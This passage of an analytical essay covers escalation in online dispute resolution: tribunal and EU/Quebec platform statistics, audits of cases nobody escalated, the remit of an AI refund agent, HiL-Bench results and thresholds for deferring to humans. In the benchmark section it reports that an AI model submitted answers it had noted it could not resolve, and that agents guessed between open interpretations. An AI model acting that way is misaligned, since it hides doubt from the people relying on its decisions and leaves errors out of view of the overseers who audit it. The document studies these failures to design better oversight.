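Comparing categories gives a rough test of the tribunal's reading that people who didn't file had mostly resolved their disputes. There were 75 claims for every 100 uses in motor vehicle injury, 28 in small claims, 14 in strata and 9 in societies and cooperatives. Differences in why people use the tool explain this range more plausibly than the tribunal's reading, which would mean that the tool resolves about nine in ten society and cooperative disputes but only a quarter of injury disputes. Someone with an injury claim probably already intends to file,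 while a condominium owner may just want to know whether barbecues are allowed.

Counting from Solution Explorer uses gives a very low escalation rate, since the 1,598 final decisions amount to 4.5 per cent of those uses. The 39 per cent and 4.5 per cent figures describe the same tribunal and differ only in the numerator and denominator used.

### The platform with the lowest rate

The European Union's platform for consumer disputes had a lower escalation rate than any of these, and the EU closed it partly for that reason. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) covers 17,461 complaints that consumers submitted in 2020. The platform automatically closed 89 per cent of them after 30 days without an agreement to use a dispute body. Traders refused 6 per cent and consumers withdrew 4 per cent. Only 1 per cent, about 175 complaints, reached a dispute body.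 Counting all the other complaints as resolved would give the platform a success rate of 99 per cent.

It would also be wrong to count those 99 per cent as failures. In a European Commission survey of the platform's users, 20 per cent of respondents said their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or elsewhere, and 19 per cent were still talking to the trader. According to the European Parliament's summary of an earlier Commission report, only about 2 per cent of cases went to a dispute body, but the parties settled up to 42 per cent themselves. The platform closed 85 per cent of complaints automatically in its first year, according to a Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor. Those complaints almost certainly included many that people had settled by email, as well as many that the trader never answered.

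Sources differ on what the often quoted 2 per cent measures. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review gives it as the share of complaints to which traders responded at all. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which abolished the platform, gives it as the share that received a positive reply, so that the platform could pass them to a dispute body. That came to about 200 cases a year. The regulation is the better authority, and the 2020 figures support it, since traders refused 6 per cent of complaints and so must have responded to more than 2 per cent.

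The EU's low escalation rate mainly measured how many traders were willing to have a dispute body judge complaints against them. A complaint could reach a dispute body only if the trader agreed, so a trader could block it by refusing or not replying. Better notices might have helped if traders hadn't seen the complaints, but they wouldn't have removed this veto. eBay's designers had avoided it by letting either party escalate alone.

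The 2020 report also shows why counting disputes one by one can mislead. Complaints about vehicle parts and accessories jumped that year, and the European Commission linked 77 per cent of them, about 860 by the report's percentages, to one problem with one trader. Those complaints would barely change an overall escalation rate, but anyone who grouped cases by trader would have noticed them immediately.

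The European Union ordered the deletion of all case data by 20 July 2025, so nobody can now find out how the unescalated complaints ended.

### Where nobody can decide

Quebec's consumer protection office runs PARLe, a platform where consumers negotiate with participating merchants. If they get stuck, either side can ask for a mediator. Nobody on the platform can impose an outcome, so its rate of escalation to a decision-maker is zero however badly the negotiations go. In a survey reported in the Office de la protection du consommateur's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025), 57 per cent wrongly believed that the office rules on disputes between consumers and merchants.

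PARLe's supporters quote its settlement rate instead. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) gives a rate of 70 per cent, with 45 per cent of cases settled in negotiation and 25 per cent in mediation, citing a 2020 article by Benyekhlef and Zhu.

The office's later records show a very different split. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Tableau de bord de gestion de l'OPC*, an internal dashboard, shows that from April to September 2023 the parties settled 619 of 921 closed cases by negotiation (67 per cent) and 56 in mediation (6 per cent). The office's *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (2026) reports a similar share of mediated settlements for April 2025 to January 2026, when a party asked for a mediator in 246 of 2,046 cases and 139 of those settled, or 7 per cent of all cases. The 25 per cent figure is either out of date or counts something else. The difference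 affects how many people to hire, because more than a third of settlements needed a human mediator on the older figures, but only one in twelve did in the 2023 records.

The settlement rate on the dashboard also depends on which cases are left out. The office reported a rate of 73 per cent, based on 675 settlements among 921 closed cases. This rate excludes another 53 cases that closed before negotiation began and 550 consumers' or merchants' cases that never connected to the platform.

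| What the 675 settlements are divided by | Cases | Settlement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed after negotiation or mediation | 921 | 73% |
| The same, plus cases closed before negotiation | 974 | 69% |
| The same, plus cases that never connected | 1,524 | 44% |
| All referrals, including 228 still in progress | 1,752 | 39% |

The 73 per cent figure describes how well negotiation works once it has started. Someone deciding whether to send consumers to the platform needs a figure closer to 44 per cent. Some people who never connected may have settled by telephone, but the dashboard has no information about them.

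PARLe's settlement rate was 68 per cent after three years, according to *PARLe* (2019), a press release from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the university group that built the platform. The reported rate was 80 per cent in 2022/23 and 70 per cent in 2024/25. The platform was taking on harder disputes during the recent fall, so the fall does not necessarily mean that quality declined. The number of participating car dealers rose from about 40 to nearly 400 within months, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *La facture* (2024) reports that 56 per cent of car disputes settle, against an average of 76 per cent.

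The arrival of car dealers can't account for the whole fall, since the rate had already dropped to 73 per cent in 2023, before most of them joined. But an operator judged only on its settlement rate would have had a reason to keep them out, even though several thousand drivers a year complain to the office about car dealers.

Participation probably also explains much of the gap between PARLe's 70 per cent and the 20 per cent in the Commission's survey. Most merchants on PARLe chose to join, so its rate comes mostly from companies willing to talk. The EU platform accepted complaints about traders who had no interest in it.

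Publishing counts for each step is a simple remedy for some of this. HMCTS (2026), the courts service for England and Wales, gives separate monthly figures for small claims referred to mediation, mediated and settled. Readers can then choose the denominator that fits their question.

### Few challenges, many reversals

People who escalate are far from a random sample of everyone in the system, so their results don't show how the rest fared. In 2024/25, for example, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel a default or non-compliance decision and approved 73 of them, or 88 per cent. It made 1,097 such decisions that year, so there were only about 8 requests for every 100 decisions.

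The tribunal generally approves a request because the respondent never received notice of the claim. Approval puts the case back into the process, and the respondent may still turn out to owe the money. Because these reversals are for lack of a hearing, the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the tribunal gets the merits wrong.

The published figures don't show how many of the roughly 1,000 respondents who left their decisions unchallenged had missed the notice. A respondent who received the notice and owes the money has no reason to ask for cancellation, but one who never received it may not know that there is a decision to cancel. If one in ten had missed it, that would be another 100 people, more than the tribunal found through requests, but the figures are equally consistent with one in a hundred or one in three.

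Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Between April 2019 and March 2022 the tribunal approved 43 per cent of cancellation requests, about half the recent rate. It seems likelier that people now make fewer weak requests, or that the tribunal has become more willing to grant them, than that default decisions have become twice as bad. The number of requests fell from about 120 a year to between 56 and 83. The same caution applies to the 30 per cent of contested moderation decisions that online platforms reversed under the EU's Digital Services Act, because users chose whether to contest decisions.

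The escalation rate and the reversal rate do not show what share of a system's mistakes escalation corrects, because neither counts mistakes in cases that were never escalated. Suppose a marketplace's software closes 10,000 disputes. A party asks for a person in 500 of them, and staff change the outcome in 200, so the escalation rate is 5 per cent and the reversal rate is 40 per cent. If the software was wrong in 1 per cent of the other 9,500 disputes, it made 95 uncaught mistakes, and escalation corrected about two-thirds of all its mistakes. If it was wrong in 20 per cent of them, it made 1,900 uncaught mistakes, and escalation corrected fewer than one in ten.

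Escalated cases could mislead in either direction. Parties may escalate mostly when the software has made an obvious mistake, in which case its other decisions are right more often than the 40 per cent suggests. But a first-time buyer who doesn't understand the categories is easier to misclassify and less likely to ask for a person. If there are many such buyers, the worst mistakes are among the cases that no employee sees.

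### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

The operator can find out by drawing a random sample of the unescalated cases and having people with authority review them. The main figure to report is the share in which the reviewer would have reached a different outcome. The marketplace in the example might sample 400 of its 9,500 cases and find 40 wrong outcomes. The estimated error rate is *p* = 40/400 = 10 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent margin is

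1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 3 percentage points.

The software probably got between 7 and 13 per cent of the 9,500 unescalated cases wrong, or about 670 to 1,230 disputes. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing the sample of 400 would take 133 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours for all 9,500.

What counts as a wrong outcome depends on how the case ended. If Ruth knowingly accepted $50 to be done with Karel, a reviewer who would have awarded $80 shouldn't count the settlement as a mistake. The reviewer should check that she knew she could ask for a person and that the money arrived. If Ruth withdrew, someone has to ask her why. For a default, the reviewer should mainly check whether Karel received the notice, and for a blocked case, whether the software interpreted the complaint correctly.

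The file alone can't answer most of these questions, since it holds only what the software was designed to collect. If the assistant never let Ruth describe the motor, her file will look like that of a customer who changed her mind. The reviewers therefore have to contact the parties, and an ordinary satisfaction survey won't be enough. The Civil Resolution Tribunal sent about 11,000 survey invitations in 2024/25, including to people who had withdrawn their claims, and received 487 completed surveys. People who abandoned a dispute out of exhaustion are probably among the least likely to complete a survey about it, so telephoning 400 people several times would give better evidence than emailing 11,000 once.

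The operator should also break the results down by type of party. Suppose the buyer should have received more in 34 of the 40 wrong outcomes, and the seller in the other 6. The software then favours sellers, which the overall error rate of 10 per cent doesn't show. The operator should also calculate a separate error rate for first-time users. If only 100 of the 400 sampled cases involve a first-time buyer and 20 of those are wrong, the estimate is 20 per cent, give or take 8 points. For a more precise figure, the operator can sample extra cases from that group and adjust the overall average to account for them.

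An audit can show whether outcomes were right, but not whether the software helped, because some of Ruth's fellow buyers would have settled with their sellers anyway. To measure the software's effect, the operator needs a comparison group. It could send a small random share of new disputes straight to a person, then compare the outcomes, the time taken and how many people gave up. None of the tribunal, EU or Quebec figures above includes a comparison group.

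The escalation rate is still worth recording because it helps an operator decide how many reviewers to employ, and a sudden change is a good reason to investigate. If the rate falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent in a week, the software may have improved, or someone may have moved the escalation button.

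## When a case lies outside an agent's remit

An audit of closed cases finds an agent's mistakes only after the money has moved. To prevent them, the agent has to hand over cases it shouldn't decide, even when neither party has complained. An agent's remit is the set of cases it has the authority, information and competence to decide. A case falls outside the remit if the agent lacks even one of these, and the right response depends on which is missing.

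### Three versions of one claim

Suppose the marketplace replaces its forms with a language-model agent that can order refunds of up to $50. The agent compares Ruth's video of the stalling motor with Karel's listing and concludes, correctly and with high confidence, that he owes her $80. Its confidence is evidence that the refund is right, but doesn't give it the authority to order one above $50. A rule outside the language model should enforce that limit, so that the payment system rejects any larger refund from the agent and the file goes to an employee. Asking Ruth wouldn't help, because she can't give the agent the marketplace's authority.

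If the agent is nearly always right about $80 claims, this rule wastes some of the employee's time. The marketplace should then raise the limit for every seller, with someone at the company accountable for the change. Letting the agent exceed the limit whenever it is highly confident would in effect remove the limit.

Now suppose the limit is $100, so the agent may decide Ruth's claim, but it is missing one fact. Some grinders cut out when the hopper is too full. Karel owes Ruth a refund if hers also stops when empty, but not if it stops only when she overfills it. The agent should ask her to film what happens when she runs it empty. An employee who received the file would have to ask for the same film, so escalating first would only delay the decision. The case needs a human decision if the film doesn't settle it, for example because Karel has a film of the same grinder running perfectly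 the day before he posted it.

The hardest case is a claim that only looks routine. Another buyer sends a video of an empty grinder stalling. The refund is below the limit, and the agent has approved a hundred similar claims. But the serial number in the video differs from the one in the seller's photographs, because the buyer has filmed a different machine. The agent has the authority to decide the claim and has both images, but it lacks the competence to see why the numbers matter. It therefore has no reason to ask a question, and the amount doesn't trigger a rule. An employee who knows this fraud should decide the claim, so the system needs a way to send it to her that doesn't depend on the agent flagging it.

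A claim can look routine because it involves a small sum, even when part of it is outside the decision-maker's authority. In one case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a woman claimed $1,502.51 for mortgage payments and insurance premiums, which the respondents paid before a tribunal member considered the case. She also wanted an order that they apply to refinance the property and release her from the mortgage. The member refused to resolve that request because it was outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. Software that sorted claims by amount would have treated hers as a small debt.

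### Who rules on the agent's authority

The Civil Resolution Tribunal checks its own authority in several steps. Its Solution Explorer classifies the problem and supplies the matching application form. If staff then see a claim that the tribunal can't resolve, they tell the applicant, according to its annual report. The applicant can withdraw the claim and get their fee back, or explain why they think the tribunal has jurisdiction and ask a tribunal member to rule. If the member rules against them, they lose the fee unless the member directs a refund. This risk discourages hopeless arguments and probably a few good ones.

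The tribunal refused to accept 207 claims in 2024/25. It describes these as 3 per cent of applications, but they were 3 per cent of the disputes it closed and 2.4 per cent of the applications it received. Refused claims made up 0.2 per cent of closed disputes about motor vehicle injuries, but 14 per cent (11 of 77) of those about societies and cooperatives. The numbers are small, but they suggest that designers should look for cases outside an agent's authority in the unusual categories, where the agent has probably also seen the fewest examples.

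The first check is provisional. Under the *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012), the tribunal opens a case if the claim appears to be within its jurisdiction and meets other basic requirements, but it can refuse the claim at any time before the final decision. This helps when the difficult part of a claim, such as the mortgage request, becomes clear only later.

The Act also treats authority, information and competence differently. The tribunal *must* refuse a claim that it considers outside its jurisdiction. If information is missing, a case manager can direct the parties to provide it. The tribunal *may* refuse a claim within its jurisdiction if the issues are too complex for its process. This discretion makes sense because complexity, unlike jurisdiction, is a matter of degree.

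Even the tribunal member doesn't make the final decision on jurisdiction, because a court can order the tribunal not to decide a claim outside it. Insurance Business' *BC tribunal walks back own ruling, refuses Co-Operators benefits jurisdiction* describes a March 2026 case in which a member declined to hear an Alberta man's claim for accident benefits. She departed from her own earlier ruling because a court decision bound her. An agent that had learned the tribunal's jurisdiction from her earlier ruling could have accepted the claim with high confidence.

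The man had filed his claim eleven months earlier. A person who applies to the wrong body can miss the deadline for the right one while she waits, so the Act stops the limitation period once she applies. After a refusal, she generally has 28 days to go to court. A marketplace could also stop its own deadlines. If its agent takes three weeks to determine that it can't decide Ruth's claim, those weeks shouldn't count toward her deadline.

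When there are thousands of applications to sort, an agent can reasonably make the first decision about its own authority, but it shouldn't make the final one. If one reading of the file determines both who is right and whether the agent may decide, a misreading can produce both a wrong decision and the apparent authority to make it. Wrong refusals are also hard to detect because they may leave no result for anyone to examine, whereas the losing party in a wrongly accepted case can object to the result. Anyone the agent turns away therefore needs a way to reach a human without the agent's agreement.

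### Whether agents notice a missing fact

HiL-Bench, a test that the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, measures whether agents ask for facts they need. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, call this skill "selective escalation", but it is only asking, because the human supplies a fact and the agent keeps the case.

The researchers started with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Half involved changing real software projects, and half involved writing SQL database queries to answer questions in plain English. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task and stored the answers in a separate registry. Of the 1,131 resulting gaps, 42 per cent were missing facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Another 36 per cent were ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle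 East, and 22 per cent were contradictions. The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5 per cent of the time without asking and at least one model passed nearly 90 per cent with every detail restored.

Each agent could ask a simulated human questions. A language model compared each question with the registry and returned the missing detail if the question targeted it. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

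Most of the gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. A dispute agent that asks all its questions on the opening form is likely to miss gaps for the same reason.

The score for asking combines recall (*R*), the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision (*P*), the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

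Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent. The researchers also measured how often the agent completed the task correctly in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | SQL, all details given | SQL, agent must ask | Software, all details given | Software, agent must ask |
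|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who wrote *HiL-Bench*, described this in a blog post as a fall from up to 89 per cent to as low as 4 per cent. Those figures seem to come from different models, but the falls for individual models are still very large. Averaged over the two kinds of task, GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 77 to 4 per cent, Gemini from 87 to 20 and Claude from 80 to 24.

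This is partly because the agent passes only if it finds every gap. If it has a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, and the gaps are independent, it finds all four in only 0.61⁴ ≈ 14 per cent of attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts is about 36 per cent, close to Claude's score on the database tasks. An agent with only one missing fact to find in Ruth's file has an easier job, so recall is a better predictor of its performance than these pass rates.

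The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Gemini found many of the gaps in the database tasks, but its questions about them were often too broad. In 45 per cent of one class of Claude's failures, it explicitly recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The operator could address failures like Claude's with a rule that blocks a decision whenever the agent has recorded an unresolved doubt, though this wouldn't help with a model that records no doubt.

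Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 points for each useful question, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward for the share of gaps found. Counting only the points for questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25 per cent chance of being useful. The model's Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and training on either kind of task also helped with the other.

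Models have improved a great deal since April. By December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77, apparently as percentages of the 300 tasks passed. It listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 38, up from 24 in the original results, so the scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even against 38, the best models had doubled the pass rate within the year. The leaderboard doesn't give their scores with all details restored, so the remaining gap is unknown. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and some of the improvement may come from developers training on similar tasks.

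The leaderboard also instructs agents to ask when they can't resolve something, which a company may forget to do. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding products on HiL-Bench tasks in May. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude Code 3 per cent. Detailed instructions about asking raised Codex to 53 per cent but Claude Code only to 15 per cent, so an operator can't assume that instructions for one agent will work for another.

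Other tests from the autumn of 2026 are less encouraging than the leaderboard. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, distinguishes between details an agent could infer from the user's history and details it could learn only by asking. The best agent asked for 44 per cent of the second kind. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, which may well lead users to stop answering.

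An agent can reach the correct outcome by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which an agent had selected the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two interpretations were still open. An operator that audited only outcomes would have counted all 78 as successes. If a dispute agent guesses in the same way, an audit needs to check whether the agent had grounds for its decision as well as whether the decision was right.

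HiL-Bench's simulated human answers any well-aimed question truthfully and completely, but real people don't always. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested agents on planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. After an agent produced a wrong plan, 43 per cent of human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of replies from a basic simulated user. The participants had no stated reason to hide anything, whereas Karel does have one if the agent asks whether he tested the grinder before posting it. In a dispute, the agent should ask both parties any question that decides the case, and ask for evidence where it can.

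Agents don't always have to wait for an answer. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents respond to missing information: they may ask and wait, ask while continuing, continue on a flagged assumption, continue on an unflagged one, or silently leave out part of the work. A flagged assumption may be enough if the parties can easily correct the result. For example, the agent could tell Ruth and Karel that it will treat the grinder as having stalled while empty unless one of them objects within two days. It shouldn't do this if silence would cost someone money they can't get back.

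### Noticing that the parties will not agree

An agent that only helps parties negotiate can record a settlement but has no authority to impose one. It therefore has to detect when the parties are not going to agree.

Researchers have studied this with a staged dispute called KODIS. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has left the other a bad review. They negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports that about one in five of these disputes end without agreement.

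One warning sign is anger answered with anger. *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution?* (Shack, 2025) describes an analysis of 2,025 staged disputes over a jersey, in which the language model GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each message. When sellers answered a buyer's anger with anger, the anger escalated and the talks failed. When sellers began with compassion, buyers tended to respond in kind, and more disputes ended in agreement. The anger may not cause the failure, since a seller who never intended to pay may also be ruder. Even if it is only a symptom, it is useful because software can detect it while the parties are still talking.

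The software could then try to calm the parties down instead of escalating. Hale and Gratch tested this in September 2026 with 164 people who played the seller against an AI buyer. A language model mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. After each message, a small model rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote to the parties.

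The AI mediator's messages reduced the negative emotion in what the sellers wrote, while the human mediators' messages had no significant effect. But the talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. Chance could easily produce these differences. The 7-point gap between the AI mediator and no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the experiment was too small to show whether the AI mediator prevented any failures.

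In one of the study's transcripts, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The buyer accepted but wouldn't apologise. The seller then wrote, "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the buyer walked away. An agent that tracked only the gap between their offers would have expected a settlement, because they had already agreed on the money.

Another approach is to predict from the parties' claims whether they will settle. *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (Tamura, 2026) uses 10,307 disputes between customers and financial companies in Japan, of which 47 per cent had settled. A model trained on summaries of both sides' claims scored 0.70 on F1, the combination of precision and recall that HiL-Bench also uses, and 0.73 when it was also trained to classify the cause of the dispute. GPT-5 scored 0.75 when its prompt included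 five similar cases with their outcomes, although Tamura warns that some of the published cases may have been in its training data.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If they measure success at identifying settlements, as F1 usually would here, a program that always predicted a settlement would have a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.64. In banking, where 63 per cent of disputes settled, it would score 0.77, better than any of the models. The models did much better than this baseline in life insurance, where only 28 per cent settled. The program would score 0.44 there, while GPT-5 with similar cases scored 0.76.

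Predictions like these are too weak for an agent to use in deciding whether Ruth and Karel get a chance to negotiate. The agent could still use one to tell Ruth early that she can ask for a decision, since she and Karel can carry on talking if the prediction is wrong. Deadlines and requests from the parties are still necessary because they work even when the agent fails to notice an impasse. A good prediction would mainly shorten the parties' wait.

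### Can an agent report a limit it does not recognise?

There is a general objection to relying on an agent to escalate its own cases:

1. An agent escalates a case on its own initiative only if it recognises that the case is outside its remit.
2. Recognising this takes much of the same knowledge as deciding the case correctly.
3. An agent that lacks the knowledge to decide a case will therefore often fail to recognise that it is out of its depth.
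4. Such cases are also the ones it is most likely to decide wrongly.

It follows that an agent's own escalations will leave out many of the cases that most need a person.

The second premise is the weak one, because it is much truer of competence than of authority or information. An agent can know that $80 is more than $50 without knowing whether the grinder was broken. It can also recognise that "quick" needs a number without knowing the number, and the rising HiL-Bench scores show that models can get better at this. But an agent can't see that two serial numbers matter unless it already knows something about the fraud. More capable models will know about more frauds, but they won't necessarily recognise when they have met one they don't know. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that agents' stated confidence now matches their average accuracy more closely, but that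 their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has improved only on some tests.

The objection therefore holds for many limits of competence. But its first premise covers only escalation that the agent initiates, and an operator can also send cases to a human in other ways.

Category rules are the simplest. The marketplace can send an employee every claim that mentions a fire or an injury, however routine the agent considers it. The rule works even if the agent doesn't understand why fires are different. But somebody has to think of the category in advance, and the agent must not control the classification. If the agent can record a claim about a scorched kitchen as a change of mind, the rule for fires won't apply to it. The software should therefore apply the rule to the buyer's own words and photographs as well as the agent's summary.

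Independent checks can catch cases that no rule describes. Suppose 100 of the marketplace's claims involve a disguised fraud, and the agent misses 60 of them. A second check that misses 40 per cent of frauds would miss 24 of those 60 if its errors were unrelated to the agent's. Another copy of the same model reading the same file may miss nearly all 60. A check that uses different evidence probably helps more than a second opinion on the same evidence. For example, a program that only compares serial numbers would catch the buyer who filmed the wrong grinder. The seller may also recognise that the machine in the video isn't his, provided the agent shows him the video before deciding.

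Random review covers cases that neither the rules nor the checks anticipated, because it selects cases regardless of how the agent rated them. The previous section's audit used it to measure how often unescalated cases end wrongly, but it can also reveal new kinds of mistake. If one claim in 500 involves the switched grinder, a random sample of 1,000 claims will contain two on average and has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who spots the switch can write a category rule or an automatic check for it. She has to know what to look for, or be curious enough to compare the photographs, so the marketplace should assign this work to experienced staff and give them enough time to do it.

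The review comes too late for sellers who have already paid. If the marketplace closed 100,000 claims that year, about 200 of them involved the same fraud. Once the reviewer finds one such claim, the marketplace can search the old files for mismatched serial numbers and reopen those cases.

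## Setting the escalation threshold

Category rules and independent checks send some cases to an employee however sure the agent is. For all the others, the marketplace has to choose a threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right that the agent needs to decide a case itself. That threshold depends on what a review costs, what a mistake costs and how often the reviewers are right.

### What a review is worth

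Suppose an employee's review costs $15 and a wrong decision costs $60 on average, including what Ruth or Karel loses. Assume for now that the employee always gets the case right. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, letting it decide costs (1 − *p*) × $60 on average, while escalating costs $15. The marketplace should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × 60 > 15, which means *p* < 1 − 15/60 = 75 per cent.

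In general, it should escalate when

*p* < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

Suppose a mistake on a claim costs $60, and a human review that catches every mistake costs $15. If the agent has a 60 per cent chance of getting a claim right, the expected cost of a mistake is $24, so a review saves $9 on average. At 90 per cent, the expected cost is only $6, so a review would cost more than it saves.

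The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject an input instead of guessing. Chow's reject option assigns a penalty to declining to answer but doesn't consider who answers instead. Research on "learning to defer" added the person who takes over. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained the predictor and the rule for handing over together. Software trained this way can learn to keep the cases that people find hard and hand over those they find easy.

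The rule requires the agent to be calibrated, meaning that it is right in 75 per cent of the cases where it states a 75 per cent chance of being right. Suppose it overstates every probability by ten points. If its true chance of being right on a claim is 70 per cent, it reports 80 per cent and keeps the claim, at an expected cost of $18, when escalating would cost $15. The marketplace's effective threshold is then 65 per cent instead of the intended 75.

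How much this matters depends on the size of the bias. Take 1,000 claims whose true probabilities run evenly from 50 to 100 per cent:

| Agent overstates its chances by | Claims escalated | Cost of reviews and mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 500 | $11,250 |
| 10 points | 300 | $11,850 |
| 20 points | 100 | $13,650 |
| 25 points or more | 0 | $15,000 |

Doubling the bias from 10 to 20 points quadruples the extra cost, from $600 to $2,400, because the agent wrongly keeps more claims and the additional ones are more costly. At 25 points the agent never escalates, and the marketplace pays exactly what it would have paid for employees to decide all 1,000 claims. A marketplace that knew the bias was 10 points everywhere could raise the threshold to 85 per cent, but the bias usually varies from one kind of case to another.

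### When the employee can be wrong too

Human reviewers err for several reasons, including how the agent presents the file to them. If an employee decides 10 per cent of escalated claims wrongly, escalating costs $15 plus 10 per cent of $60, or $21. The marketplace should then escalate only when (1 − *p*) × 60 > 21, so the threshold drops from 75 to 65 per cent. If *q* is the employee's probability of being right, the rule becomes

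*p* < *q* − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

In this formula, *q* is the employee's accuracy on escalated claims, which are probably harder than average. An employee who is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right on only 75 per cent of escalated claims, in which case the threshold should be 50 per cent. A marketplace that used her overall accuracy would pay for reviews that improve too few decisions to be worth $15.

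Her accuracy may also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled. If the employee is right 90 per cent of the time in the morning and 80 per cent by late afternoon, the threshold falls from 65 to 55 per cent. It may be better to hold a borderline claim that arrives at five o'clock until she is fresh.

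### A hundred reviews for a thousand claims

With the same even spread of claims, a threshold of 65 per cent sends 300 of the 1,000 to employees. If they have time for only 100 and every mistake costs the same, they should review the 100 claims that the agent is most likely to get wrong, which lowers the threshold to 55 per cent. Because employees' capacity now determines the threshold, small changes in the cost of a review no longer affect it.

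Managers can still use the costs to estimate the value of an extra review when reviewers are short. At the cut-off, an employee is 35 percentage points more likely to be right than the agent, so an extra review is worth about $21 (35 per cent of $60). The marketplace currently pays $15 per review and would gain from buying a few more at any price below about $21. The gap between value and price is a better argument for hiring than a complaint that staff are busy.

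Limited capacity also means that the marketplace only needs the agent to rank its cases correctly by confidence. If the agent adds ten points to every probability, the same 100 claims still have the lowest confidence, so the bias doesn't change which claims are escalated.

Claims differ in their stakes as well, which makes confidence alone a poor way to rank them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on impact, cost and whether a review can fix the problem. The net gain from a review is

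(*q* − *p*) × cost of an error − cost of a review.

For a claim with *p* = 55 per cent, *q* = 90 per cent and $60 at stake, the net gain from review is $6. If a mistake would cost $400 and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it, the net gain is $25, so the employee should review that claim first even though the agent is surer of it. If the only evidence is two conflicting accounts, the employee may do no better than the agent, and the review would then lose $15.

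When people could review a fifth of the outputs on that paper's benchmark, the two ranking methods performed nearly equally on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but this advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can correct.

Reviewers more often have a queue than a fixed quota. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the cost of a review, so the threshold falls as the backlog grows. Suppose employees finish one claim an hour and each hour of waiting costs the parties 50 cents. A claim that joins 19 others takes 20 hours, which adds $10 to the $15 cost of a review. If employees are right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold drops from 65 to about 48 per cent. The full calculation also counts the delay to claims that arrive later, which lowers the threshold further.

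In their test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but a large difference when they were slower. The drawback for a marketplace is that a threshold that moves with the backlog might send Ruth's claim to a human on a quiet Tuesday but to the agent on the Monday after Christmas. A fixed threshold, with temporary staff for busy weeks, costs more but treats similar claims the same way.

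Unlike the simple rule, the algorithm from Saketos and colleagues also accounts for the fact that an operator learns whether the agent was right only when a person reviews the case. If the agent happens to be right in the first few reviewed cases where it reports 80 per cent confidence, the system may stop escalating such cases, and the operator may never learn that the agent is right in only 60 per cent of them. The algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the agent's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that were not escalated solves the same problem with less mathematics.

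### Do language models apply such a rule?

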